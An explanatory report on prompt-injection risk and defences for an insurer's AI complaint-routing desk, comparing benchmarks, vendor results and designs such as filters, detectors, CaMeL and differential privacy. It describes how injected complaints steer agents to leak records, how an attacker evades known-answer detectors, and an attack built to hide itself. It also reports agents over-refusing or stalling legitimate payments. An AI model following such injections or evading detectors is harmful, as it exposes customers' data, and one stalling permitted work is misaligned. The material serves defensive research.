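These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

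The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not change Article 15 or the list in Annex III. It does allow a high-risk system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

An emergency-call system in service before December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

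The delay does not affect data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. The insurer must therefore already protect the personal data its desk processes, whether or not the system counts as high-risk.

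## What tests show when accuracy and confidentiality are scored together

The insurer needs accuracy and security figures for each system to choose between a more accurate one and a more secure one, but most tests provide only one of the two. CRMArena-Pro, which Salesforce released in 2025, is closest to the insurer's situation because it covers both the routing of customer cases and requests for confidential data. AgentDojo, a common test for agents, measures both ordinary performance and resistance to injection, but its agents do jobs such as paying bills rather than routing cases. AI developers also publish injection results for new models, but they usually don't report how well the model did its ordinary work during the test.

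### CRMArena-Pro

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the records of two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. Working copies of Salesforce's customer-management software held 29,101 records for the first company and 54,569 for the second, which the agents could search with two query tools. Between 62% and 67% of the professional Salesforce users recruited to check the data rated it realistic or very realistic.

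The test has 19 tasks in sales and customer service, with 100 queries per task for each company. In the case-routing task, the agent receives a new customer case and a policy for assigning it. Under the policy, the case goes to the employee who has closed the most cases about a similar problem. Ties are broken by experience with the product, then by current workload. The agent must return exactly that employee's identifier to be marked correct. This is probably harder than choosing one of the insurer's 16 queues, because the agent has to search old cases and count them.

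Another 480 queries ask for confidential information, which brings the total to 4,280. They are divided equally between three kinds of data:

- other customers' private details, such as phone numbers and orders
- internal figures, such as how long sales take to complete
- company knowledge not meant for the public, such as the rules for deciding which sales leads are worth pursuing

The correct response is always to refuse. GPT-4o read each agent's actions and judged whether it had clearly done so.

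Routing was among the tasks the agents did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, got 83% of case and sales-lead assignments right at the first company and 90% at the second, while GPT-4o got 26% and 29%. When Gemini had to get the details from a simulated user over several messages, its scores fell to 54.5% and 40%.

### What a confidentiality instruction cost

With their standard instructions, the agents almost never refused a confidential request. Huang and colleagues then added instructions to refuse all three kinds of confidential request. The table shows the effect on five of the nine models for single-message queries to the business-to-business company.

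| Model | Tasks completed, standard instructions | Tasks completed, with confidentiality rules | Requests refused, standard instructions | Requests refused, with confidentiality rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8% | 33.1% | 0.4% | 24.2% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 12.6% | 0.4% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

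Gemini 2.5 Pro went from refusing one of the 240 confidential requests per company to refusing 58. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed to refuse about three-quarters of them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that there is a clear trade-off between confidentiality and task completion, but the evidence that task completion fell is weaker than the evidence that confidentiality improved. Across all nine models, task completion fell by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for most of that. Each score is based on 200 questions, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini appears to have gained confidentiality without losing task completion, but it completed so few tasks to begin with that its score had little room to fall.

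The average loss was larger in conversations with several messages, at 2.5 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11 points, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 6. The rules also worked less well in these conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate dropped to 47.9%.

### Why these refusal rates are not leak rates

The requests for confidential information in CRMArena-Pro were direct questions from a supposed customer, not injections hidden in material that the agent had to process. A model that refuses a direct question about another customer's phone number might still disclose it when a complaint presents the disclosure as part of the job, as GPT-4o did with the disguised requests in Rahman and Kim's experiment.

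The judge also counted refusals rather than disclosures. If an agent searched for a phone number, found nothing and said so, it failed the test without leaking anything. An agent that gave the wrong number also failed. Since these agents often got ordinary questions wrong, a refusal rate near zero doesn't mean they disclosed nearly everything.

For an insurer, the most important gap is that Huang and colleagues did not measure the trade-off on routing. The completion figures in the table come from answering questions about help articles and working out which database entry an ambiguous name refers to. Confidentiality rules might have less effect on routing, because an employee's identifier or a queue name rarely looks like something to withhold, but they might also make a model refuse complaints that are full of personal details.

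The models date from July 2024 to April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, gives more recent figures on careless disclosure. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol sent out data improperly in 14.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. A policy requiring the user's approval for certain actions lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged at 4.5%.

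Newer models therefore seem to handle confidential data more carefully, although OpenAI's test is too different from CRMArena-Pro for a direct comparison. OpenAI also does not report how many tasks each model completed alongside these rates, so a model could have scored well by completing fewer tasks.

### AgentDojo's three scores

AgentDojo has an agent carry out a user's request in a simulated workplace, where one of the agent's tools returns text containing an attacker's instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *AgentDojo* (2024). The version in current use combines users' tasks with attackers' goals in 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Of these, 560 are set in an office workspace and the rest in banking, travel and the chat program Slack. Researchers usually report three scores:

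- *Utility without attack* is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker in the same run. The original definition of utility under attack excludes runs with "adversarial side effects", but *SecOPD* treats the scores as overlapping, so it isn't always clear whether a published figure includes such runs.

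*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, completed 89.5% of users' tasks when there was no attack, and that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success rate to zero, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place.

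An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent is reluctant to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, resisted every attack under the default instructions. The researchers read what it had done and found that it often put off payments with incomplete details. They added an instruction to act without asking for clarification so that the test would measure resistance to attacks. A routing agent that sends every difficult complaint to a person will also look secure, so operators should check for the same problem.

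Training can make a model more secure without making it less useful. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), further training of a small Llama model cut attack success on AgentDojo's easiest tasks from 4.2% to 0.9%. Utility under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, though the margins of error overlap. The original model's low attack success rate is weak evidence of security, because a model that completes only a quarter of its users' tasks may also be too weak to carry out an attacker's.

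Utility under attack is the hardest of the three scores to interpret. All five attacks in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) lowered it, and attacks that succeeded more often tended to lower it more. One attack was designed to make the agent return to the user's task afterwards. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded about as often as another attack but left utility 11.4 points higher, which would make it harder to notice. Some of the apparent damage comes from the way AgentDojo inserts its attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's text, so no agent could complete the task, however well it resisted the attack.

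At the insurer, the hostile complaint is itself the message to be sorted. The company has little reason to care whether an attacker's invented complaint reaches the right team, except that a correct label makes the attack harder to notice. It matters more whether the system still routes honest complaints correctly when it has defences or has stored hostile complaints as examples.

AgentDojo's attack success rate combines data theft with other goals, so it is also not a leak rate. The score doesn't directly apply to a desk where the model only returns a label, because each goal requires the agent to call a tool. The results are more relevant to the insurer's agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo* succeeded 66.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the user left the most to the agent's judgement, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. This suggests that "choose a queue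 for this complaint" is a safer instruction than "deal with this complaint", even with the same model and tools.

### Injection results for the newest models

Many of the latest figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests and turns successful attacks into tests. The contests have close ties to the developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with staff from British and American government AI institutes, are among the co-authors of the paper on one of them, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

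In the table, "within 15 attempts" means the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks on the same scenario succeeds.

| Model | Who ran or designed the test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, reported by Anthropic | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0.21% on average |
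| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test, reported by Anthropic | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.77% on average |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The two cards give different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably used different attacks or settings. Comparisons within each card are therefore more reliable than the comparison between cards, in which Claude Opus 5 appears about four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Both cards show a large improvement over the developer's previous model. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts.

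OpenAI's own test uses GPT-Red, a model the company trained to find successful attacks. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so a high score partly shows that this training worked against the same attacker. Gray Swan's higher figure for Astra is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although it allows 15 attempts and OpenAI's average does not. The tests also rank some models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect-injection test, at 2.94% against 3.77%. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic reported, Sol was the most resistant GPT-5.6 model.

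Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of about 2.3%.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models, including some from November 2026. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The article gives no separate injection figure for Claude Opus 5.5. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher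 Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Both are open-weight models, which organisations can run on their own computers. An insurer might choose one to keep complaints private within the company, and so end up with a model that follows a stranger's instructions much more readily.

These percentages cover several kinds of harm, so they don't show how often an attacker could extract a customer record through a complaint. Gray Swan's tests for OpenAI included data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments, and involved programming, tools and computer use. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is more relevant because it tests whether attackers can steal data during ordinary business tasks. PromptArmor, which sells security services, claims that no other known benchmark has a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker showed a 2.5% rate for the same model.

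### A joint test for an intake system

None of the established benchmarks measures routing accuracy and data leakage on the same system under injection, though a less prominent one may. CRMArena-Pro includes routing and confidential data but no injections, while AgentDojo includes injections but no routing. *SecInfer* (2025) comes close by measuring how accurately a model sorts news articles by topic with and without an attack. But it tests data theft separately, on a different benchmark where an attack succeeds if the model calls a tool the attacker chose.

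The insurer could run the missing test with an invented company and no real customer data. It would build three versions of the desk with the same model: one that returns a label without seeing past complaints, one that returns a label after seeing past complaints as examples, and an agent with access to customer records and email. Each store of data would contain its own canaries.

The honest complaints should include difficult cases, such as a customer who asks the company to forward a letter or complains that it disclosed her address. Two employees would independently label each of about 1,000 complaints, so the insurer would know how often people disagree about the right queue.

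Testers would make the hostile complaints by adding an injection to honest ones. They could then compare each pair to see whether the injection had changed which queue the complaint went to. An informed, adaptive attacker would send the hostile complaints in campaigns of 20. With 300 campaigns for each version of the desk, this would take 18,000 submissions, which software could generate and send.

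For the agent, the testers should record the queue and any leak together for each hostile complaint:

| | No data reached the attacker | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Right queue | The attack failed or had no visible effect | A theft that staff would probably miss |
| Wrong queue | The injection changed or confused the sorting | A theft that might attract attention |

Separate averages would hide the difference between these outcomes. If 80% of hostile complaints reached the right queue and 10% leaked data, anywhere from none to all of the leaks could have come from correctly sorted complaints. A single label from a label-only desk may carry only part of a secret, so the testers would have to count leaks from those desks per campaign.

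They would then repeat the test with one change at a time, such as adding a confidentiality instruction or removing customers' names from the examples. This would show how each change affected routing accuracy and leakage on the same desk.

A final stage would add the hostile complaints to the archive the desk draws its examples from, then send the honest complaints again. In a survey of work up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to the next. An injection that failed on the day it arrived could still affect how the system sorts another customer's complaint months later.

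## Defences and what they cost in accuracy

Some defences try to stop the model from following injected text. Others limit what the model can do when an attacker controls it. The insurer could use both. An attacker may get past a filter by rewording a complaint. If the operator has also disconnected the model from its records, the attacker can't use the model to extract them, however the complaint is worded.

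### Marking untrusted text and warning the model

The simplest defences change only the prompt. In *spotlighting*, the operator puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. In *sandwiching*, the operator repeats the task after the untrusted text, so that the prompt ends with the operator's instructions.

Shi and colleagues tested four prompt defences on Gemini 2.0, using the scenario in which the attacker wants a passport number copied into a shared calendar event. Three, including spotlighting, made little difference. The fourth was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. The strongest attack they tried, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the hostile text, succeeded every time without the warning and 10.8% of the time with it, even when the attacker optimised the text against the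 warning. A description of injection attacks placed before the untrusted text worked much less well, so position seems to matter.

Such a warning should barely reduce accuracy at a label-only desk, because the model there never needs to reveal private information. It suits an agent less well, because a customer may reasonably ask for details of her own claim. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works best in simple tests like theirs, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call. The wording can also matter, as it did for the confidentiality rule that Rahman and Kim tested.

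### Training a model to resist

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks. Automated attackers produced thousands of hostile texts that had worked on an earlier version. The team used the warning to obtain safe responses to these texts, then trained the model on the responses in which it did the user's task and ignored the injection.

Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks better than new ones generated against it. A set of 1,799 prompts that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Among the new attacks, the strongest method succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

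Adding the warning to the trained model brought the calendar figure down to 6.2%, lower than either defence achieved alone. Shi and colleagues noticed no loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 scored as well as other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't measure routing accuracy, so an insurer would still have to test that.

Researchers have found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The newest models resist injection much better in Gray Swan's tests, but an upgrade won't necessarily make an operator's system safer.

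### DataFilter

An operator who cannot retrain a commercial model can put a filter in front of it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to copy a text but leave out any injected instructions. The main model then reads only the copy.

They began with 19,000 ordinary pairs of an instruction and data. They left one copy of each pair unchanged to teach the filter to return clean text intact. They inserted an instruction from a different pair into three other copies, using three simple styles of attack and varying the position. They also truncated some of the clean texts, because early versions of the filter tended to remove an injection and then invent an ending.

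The filter uses the operator's instruction as well as the data to determine which requests to keep. An early version without the instruction blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark by deleting everything that looked like a command, including harmless items on a to-do list. At the insurer, a filter like that would delete "please call me before Friday" from an honest complaint.

With GPT-4o as the main model, DataFilter cut the success of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack from 42.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The filter added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. It performed poorly when the operator's prompt was very long, so an insurer whose prompt describes 16 queues would need to give the filter a shorter version of the task.

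### Known-answer detection

A *detector* labels a text as clean or hostile without rewriting it. In *known-answer detection*, the operator tests whether the text diverts a second model from its instructions. The software generates a random word, instructs this model to repeat it and ignore everything that follows, and then adds the complaint. If the model repeats the word, the software treats the complaint as clean. If it doesn't, the model has probably followed an instruction in the complaint.

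The best-known version, DataSentinel, uses a detector model trained to be especially easy to distract. Its developers reported almost perfect detection, but Choudhary and colleagues showed that the method has a flaw that more training is unlikely to fix. The attacker doesn't know the random word, but it is in the same context as the complaint, so an injected instruction can tell the model to repeat the word if it is being tested and to do the attacker's task otherwise.

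They express the chance of missing such an attack as

$$P(\text{miss}) = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the chance that the detector follows the operator's test despite the injection, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the chance that it follows the injection, which also produces the right word. Training the detector to be easily distracted lowers $\varepsilon_1$ but raises $\varepsilon_2$.

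In one set of experiments, the detector DataSentinel caught only 5% of the hostile texts when the attacker's task was to sort messages into spam and non-spam. With DataSentinel in place, Claude 4 Sonnet, the main model, did the attacker's task correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% without a detector. DataSentinel did better when the attacker wanted a summary, a task its developers had used in training, but still missed almost half of those attacks.

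Detectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of honest complaints, a rate Shi and colleagues consider high. With 10,000 honest complaints and 20 attacks a year, it would flag 120 complaints, 100 of them honest. The insurer should therefore send flagged complaints to an employee instead of rejecting them.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

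The study of twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All their automated attacks repeatedly generate hostile texts, score how well each one works, and revise the best. One version trains a language model to write better attacks, and another uses a model to vary the most successful texts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

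With spotlighting or sandwiching in place, as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, but over 95% of the adaptive ones did. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The automated search got past three detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

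The result for the DataSentinel defence matters most for intake systems, because it involved classification. The researchers got a model meant to classify text as positive or negative to classify it as spam or non-spam instead, and got a spam classifier to judge sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. One successful text redefined the task without telling the model to ignore anything, and such a redefinition is hard to distinguish from a legitimate clarification.

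We can infer little from these percentages about how often a stranger using a web form would succeed. The researchers allowed themselves ample computing power and access to each detector's confidence scores. A complainant using only the live form has neither advantage, though an informed attacker might. Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, after bypassing eight defences more than half the time.

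Later researchers have largely accepted the criticism. Wang and colleagues obtained results for DataFilter from one of Nasr's co-authors, who used the automated search. The table combines those results with Wang and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Strongest of four standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
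| Spotlighting | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter did best in both columns of attacks, but a determined attacker still usually succeeded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard an attacker who knows the whole system as an unrealistic worst case. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks. A filter is therefore worth having for the insurer, but it shouldn't be the only protection for the customer database.

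### Giving the model less to steal

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. For the insurer, it starts with removing the data that sorting doesn't need, such as customers' names in past complaints.

Wang and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted text. Even the strongest standard attack then succeeded only 6.9% of the time, but the share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 68.0%, presumably because the model sometimes left out a tool it later needed. An intake system can avoid much of this loss. It does the same task for every complaint, so an engineer can choose the tools once and test the choice.

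Limiting access to the submitter's own records is harder, because a public form doesn't prove who is writing. If the desk opened any record whose policy number appeared in a complaint, a landlord who knew a tenant's number could gain access to the tenant's file. It is safer to send anything based on a record only to the contact address already in it. A customer who has changed her email address might then miss a reply, so staff would need another way to verify her identity.

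**Fixed destinations.** The list of permitted destinations that worked in Rahman and Kim's tests would also suit the insurer, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies a similar idea to ChatGPT. The insurer should enforce the restriction in the network as well as in the model's text, since researchers got around Salesforce's check on web addresses by using name lookups. The restriction has little effect on sorting accuracy, because choosing a queue doesn't require contacting outside websites.

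One defence is to have an employee approve sensitive actions, such as sending a customer's file. The software should show the exact recipient and contents in plain text, because an injection could distort a summary written by the model. Approval probably works better for a few unusual actions than for hundreds of routine replies, which an employee may stop reading closely. In OpenAI's tests, an approval policy reduced improper disclosure in one model but not in another.

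### Separating reading from acting

Many agents need to read untrusted text and use powerful tools, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the two apart. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

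One way to follow the rule is to plan the system's steps in advance, using only trusted instructions, so that the untrusted text can only supply details. Another is to have a model without tools read the untrusted text, and give the tools to a second model that never reads it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines these approaches. At the insurer it would work roughly like this:

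1. A planning model reads the operator's instructions, but not the complaint, and writes a short program. The program might extract the policy number, look up the type of insurance and choose a queue.
2. A reading model without tools extracts the policy number and the subject from the complaint.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
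4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against the operator's rules. It would stop one customer's bank details from going to another customer, for example.

Hostile text cannot add a step to the program or trigger a tool call that the rules forbid, even if the reading model does everything the attacker asks. This guarantee depends on trustworthy instructions, correct rules and software that enforces them. It doesn't cover the values that the reading model returns, so a complainant could still cause the model to return "urgent".

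*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own design on AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes Progent, which restricts tool calls. Tokens are a rough measure of running cost.

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Standard attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
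| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. These figures come from a competing system's developers, and a small model may be poor at writing the programs CaMeL needs. An engineer at the insurer could write one program for all complaints, which would avoid the model's planning errors.

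### How AgentSys limits what comes back

AgentSys lets the main agent plan as it goes. Before calling a tool, the agent specifies which pieces of information it needs, such as a name and an email address, and in what form. A temporary worker model then reads the tool's output and returns only those pieces. The main agent never receives the original text, so an injection cannot stay in its context and influence later decisions.

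Wen and colleagues give evidence that this persistence matters. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time in the first result and 15.4% in the second. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a concern for the insurer because its agent reads the complaint first.

A worker can call further tools if needed. When a call could change something or send something out, another model checks it against the user's request and a list of earlier calls. If that model rejects the call, the system removes instructions from the text and tries again.

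The researchers removed each part in turn to find out which were responsible for the result. With isolated workers but no checker or cleaning, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time and the agent completed 56.1% of its tasks. With checking and cleaning but no isolation, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. Cleaning every text, whether or not the checker had flagged it, reduced attack success to 0.2% but also task completion to 50.9%, because it removed useful information.

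An injected instruction can still reach the main agent, because a field meant for a name can hold any text. The software also accepts any reply in a valid data format, without strictly enforcing the list of requested fields. Attacks that tried to exploit this with an instruction to add an extra field succeeded 1.4% of the time, up from 0.8%. Repeated automated revision of the instruction raised the success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks.

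AgentSys's figure is much lower than DataFilter's 83%, but the two tests used different attack methods, which favours AgentSys in the comparison. The insurer could close most of the remaining gap by accepting only one of 16 queue names, one of 4 priorities and a policy number in the right format. A policy number cannot hold an instruction, and the other fields accept only values the operator has written.

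### Tracking where data came from

*Information-flow control* labels every piece of data and keeps the label attached as the system uses the data. A label can record whether the data came from a trusted source. Wen and colleagues describe two systems, F-Secure and RTBAS, that use such labels to block privileged actions triggered by outside text.

Another label can record who may read the data. If $R(x)$ is the set of people allowed to read $x$, then anything the system produces from $x$ and $y$ gets the label

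$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

so only people who may read both can read the result. Suppose Anna's complaint has the label {Anna, staff} and Ben's has {Ben, staff}. If a model reads both and writes a reply, the reply's label is {staff}, and the software refuses to send it to Anna. The software doesn't need to inspect the wording, so encoding or translating Ben's details wouldn't help an attacker.

The guarantee depends on correct labels and on software that checks every output channel. A response time or name lookup that the software doesn't track could still leak data.

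This defence also blocks harmless outputs. If the model has seen Ben's complaint as an example, even the queue name for Anna's complaint gets the label {staff}, so a strict system couldn't tell Anna which team has her case. The operator can make an exception for queue names, but each one can then carry up to 4 bits of information. Replacing Ben's complaint with an invented one avoids the problem, because the queue name then depends only on Anna's complaint and data that anyone may see.

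### Differential privacy for past complaints

If invented examples don't work well enough, the insurer can limit how much any real complaint affects the result. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let $M(D)$ be the queue the desk chooses when its archive of past complaints is $D$. The desk is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$P(M(D) = y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') = y)$$

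for every queue $y$ and every two archives $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one complaint. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

One way to achieve this is by voting. The insurer permanently divides the archive into 40 groups, so that each complaint belongs to only one. For each new submission, the model runs 40 times, each time with examples from a different group, and each answer counts as one vote for a queue. The software adds random noise to the 16 queues' vote totals and reveals only the queue with the highest noisy total. Replacing one past complaint can move at most one vote from one queue to another. Adding Laplace noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each total is enough to hide that change.

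The guarantee holds even if the submission hijacks all 40 runs, because the landlord's target is still in only one group. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a landlord who was 50% sure that a tenant had complained could become at most 73% sure after learning the queue. If the tenant had complained several times, the insurer would have to keep all those complaints in the same group.

The noise reduces accuracy mainly on ambiguous complaints. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it would overturn a vote of 30 to 10 about once in 7,000 complaints, but it would overturn a vote of 21 to 19 about 28% of the time. Running the model 40 times also costs much more than running it once.

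Repeated submissions are a bigger problem, because the privacy losses add up. After 20 submissions at $\varepsilon = 1$, the total is 20, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, the insurer would need $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for each submission. The noise would then have a scale of 40, as large as the whole vote, and the system would usually choose the wrong queue.

The insurer could instead use a differentially private method once to generate a set of invented complaints, then use that set for every submission. Further submissions wouldn't add to the privacy loss, because processing them wouldn't involve the real archive. The invented complaints might miss rare problems, which could make the desk worse at sorting unusual cases.

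### The complaints desk before and after

The table applies these measures to the agent version of the desk.

| Part of the desk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming complaint | The agent reads it directly | A filter and a detector check it first, and staff review anything suspicious |
| Model | One agent reads complaints and holds all the tools | A resistant model reads complaints and has no tools |
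| Examples | Similar past complaints from real customers | Invented complaints |
| Customer records | The agent can search all of them | Ordinary software looks up the policy number and uses only the product type and policy status |
| Answer | Free text and tool calls | A queue, a priority and a policy number, with anything else discarded |
| Reply | The agent writes it and chooses the recipient | Fixed wording that doesn't name the team |

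In the new design, the worst a complainant can do through the model is misroute a complaint, give it the wrong priority or supply a false policy number. The filter and the resistant model now protect the sorting, and nothing confidential depends on them.

The fixed reply also prevents a leak that doesn't involve prompt injection. If the reply named the team handling the complaint, someone with a tenant's policy number could submit a complaint and learn whether the policy had ended by seeing whether the cancelled-policies team answered. Staff who contact complainants later would have to verify the complainants' identities before discussing a policy.

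### Which routing decisions get worse

A model that sees only the complaint can probably sort most messages that describe the problem clearly. It will do worse when the right queue depends on something the customer hasn't written:

- **Missing product.** A complaint may give a policy number without mentioning whether the policy covers a home or a car.
- **Policy status.** A customer may not know that her policy has lapsed, so nothing in her complaint would point to the cancelled-policies queue.
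- **Earlier cases.** "It has happened again" may belong with the person who handled the previous complaint.
- **Priority.** A serious illness recorded in the file might make an ordinary delay urgent.

The new design handles the first two with a database lookup whose results are kept out of the model's input. Software could do the same for an open case or a priority flag. CRMArena-Pro's routing task suggests that software could handle even more of the routing, since the task's policy depends on counts of old cases, which a database can calculate without a language model. The hardest cases are complaints that can't be understood without reading earlier correspondence. Sending these to staff protects the data but reduces the time saved by automation.

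### Does strict separation remove the value of an agent?

People buy agents for their ability to decide what to do after reading a message, and a system that fixes every step in advance loses much of it. Wang and colleagues argue that defences built into the system's design work for only a limited range of tasks, and lose the most usefulness when the untrusted text is supposed to influence what happens next. Routing complaints seems to be this kind of task, because the complaint determines which queue it goes to. Wen and colleagues found an even larger loss with IsolateGPT, another strict design, which stopped every attack but completed only 6.3% of its tasks.

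*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure with current models, so it is more useful to ask which limited agents can still do valuable work. AgentSys gives this view some support, because it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent. However, its guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's, and a few attacks still succeeded against it.

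The reply is convincing for sorting. The complaint has to influence which queue it goes to, but the system can limit that influence to one choice from a fixed list, so that the complaint doesn't also affect which records the system opens or where it sends them. An insurer that mainly wants complaints to reach the right team would lose little from this limit.

The objection is stronger for personal replies. The original agent could tell the customer with the burst pipe that it had found the earlier refusal, but the new desk can't. The insurer could restore some of this ability once an employee has verified the customer's identity. A separate assistant could read her complaint and her file, with no access to anyone else's, and draft a reply for the employee to send. An injection in her complaint could still spoil the draft, but it could expose no customer data except her own.
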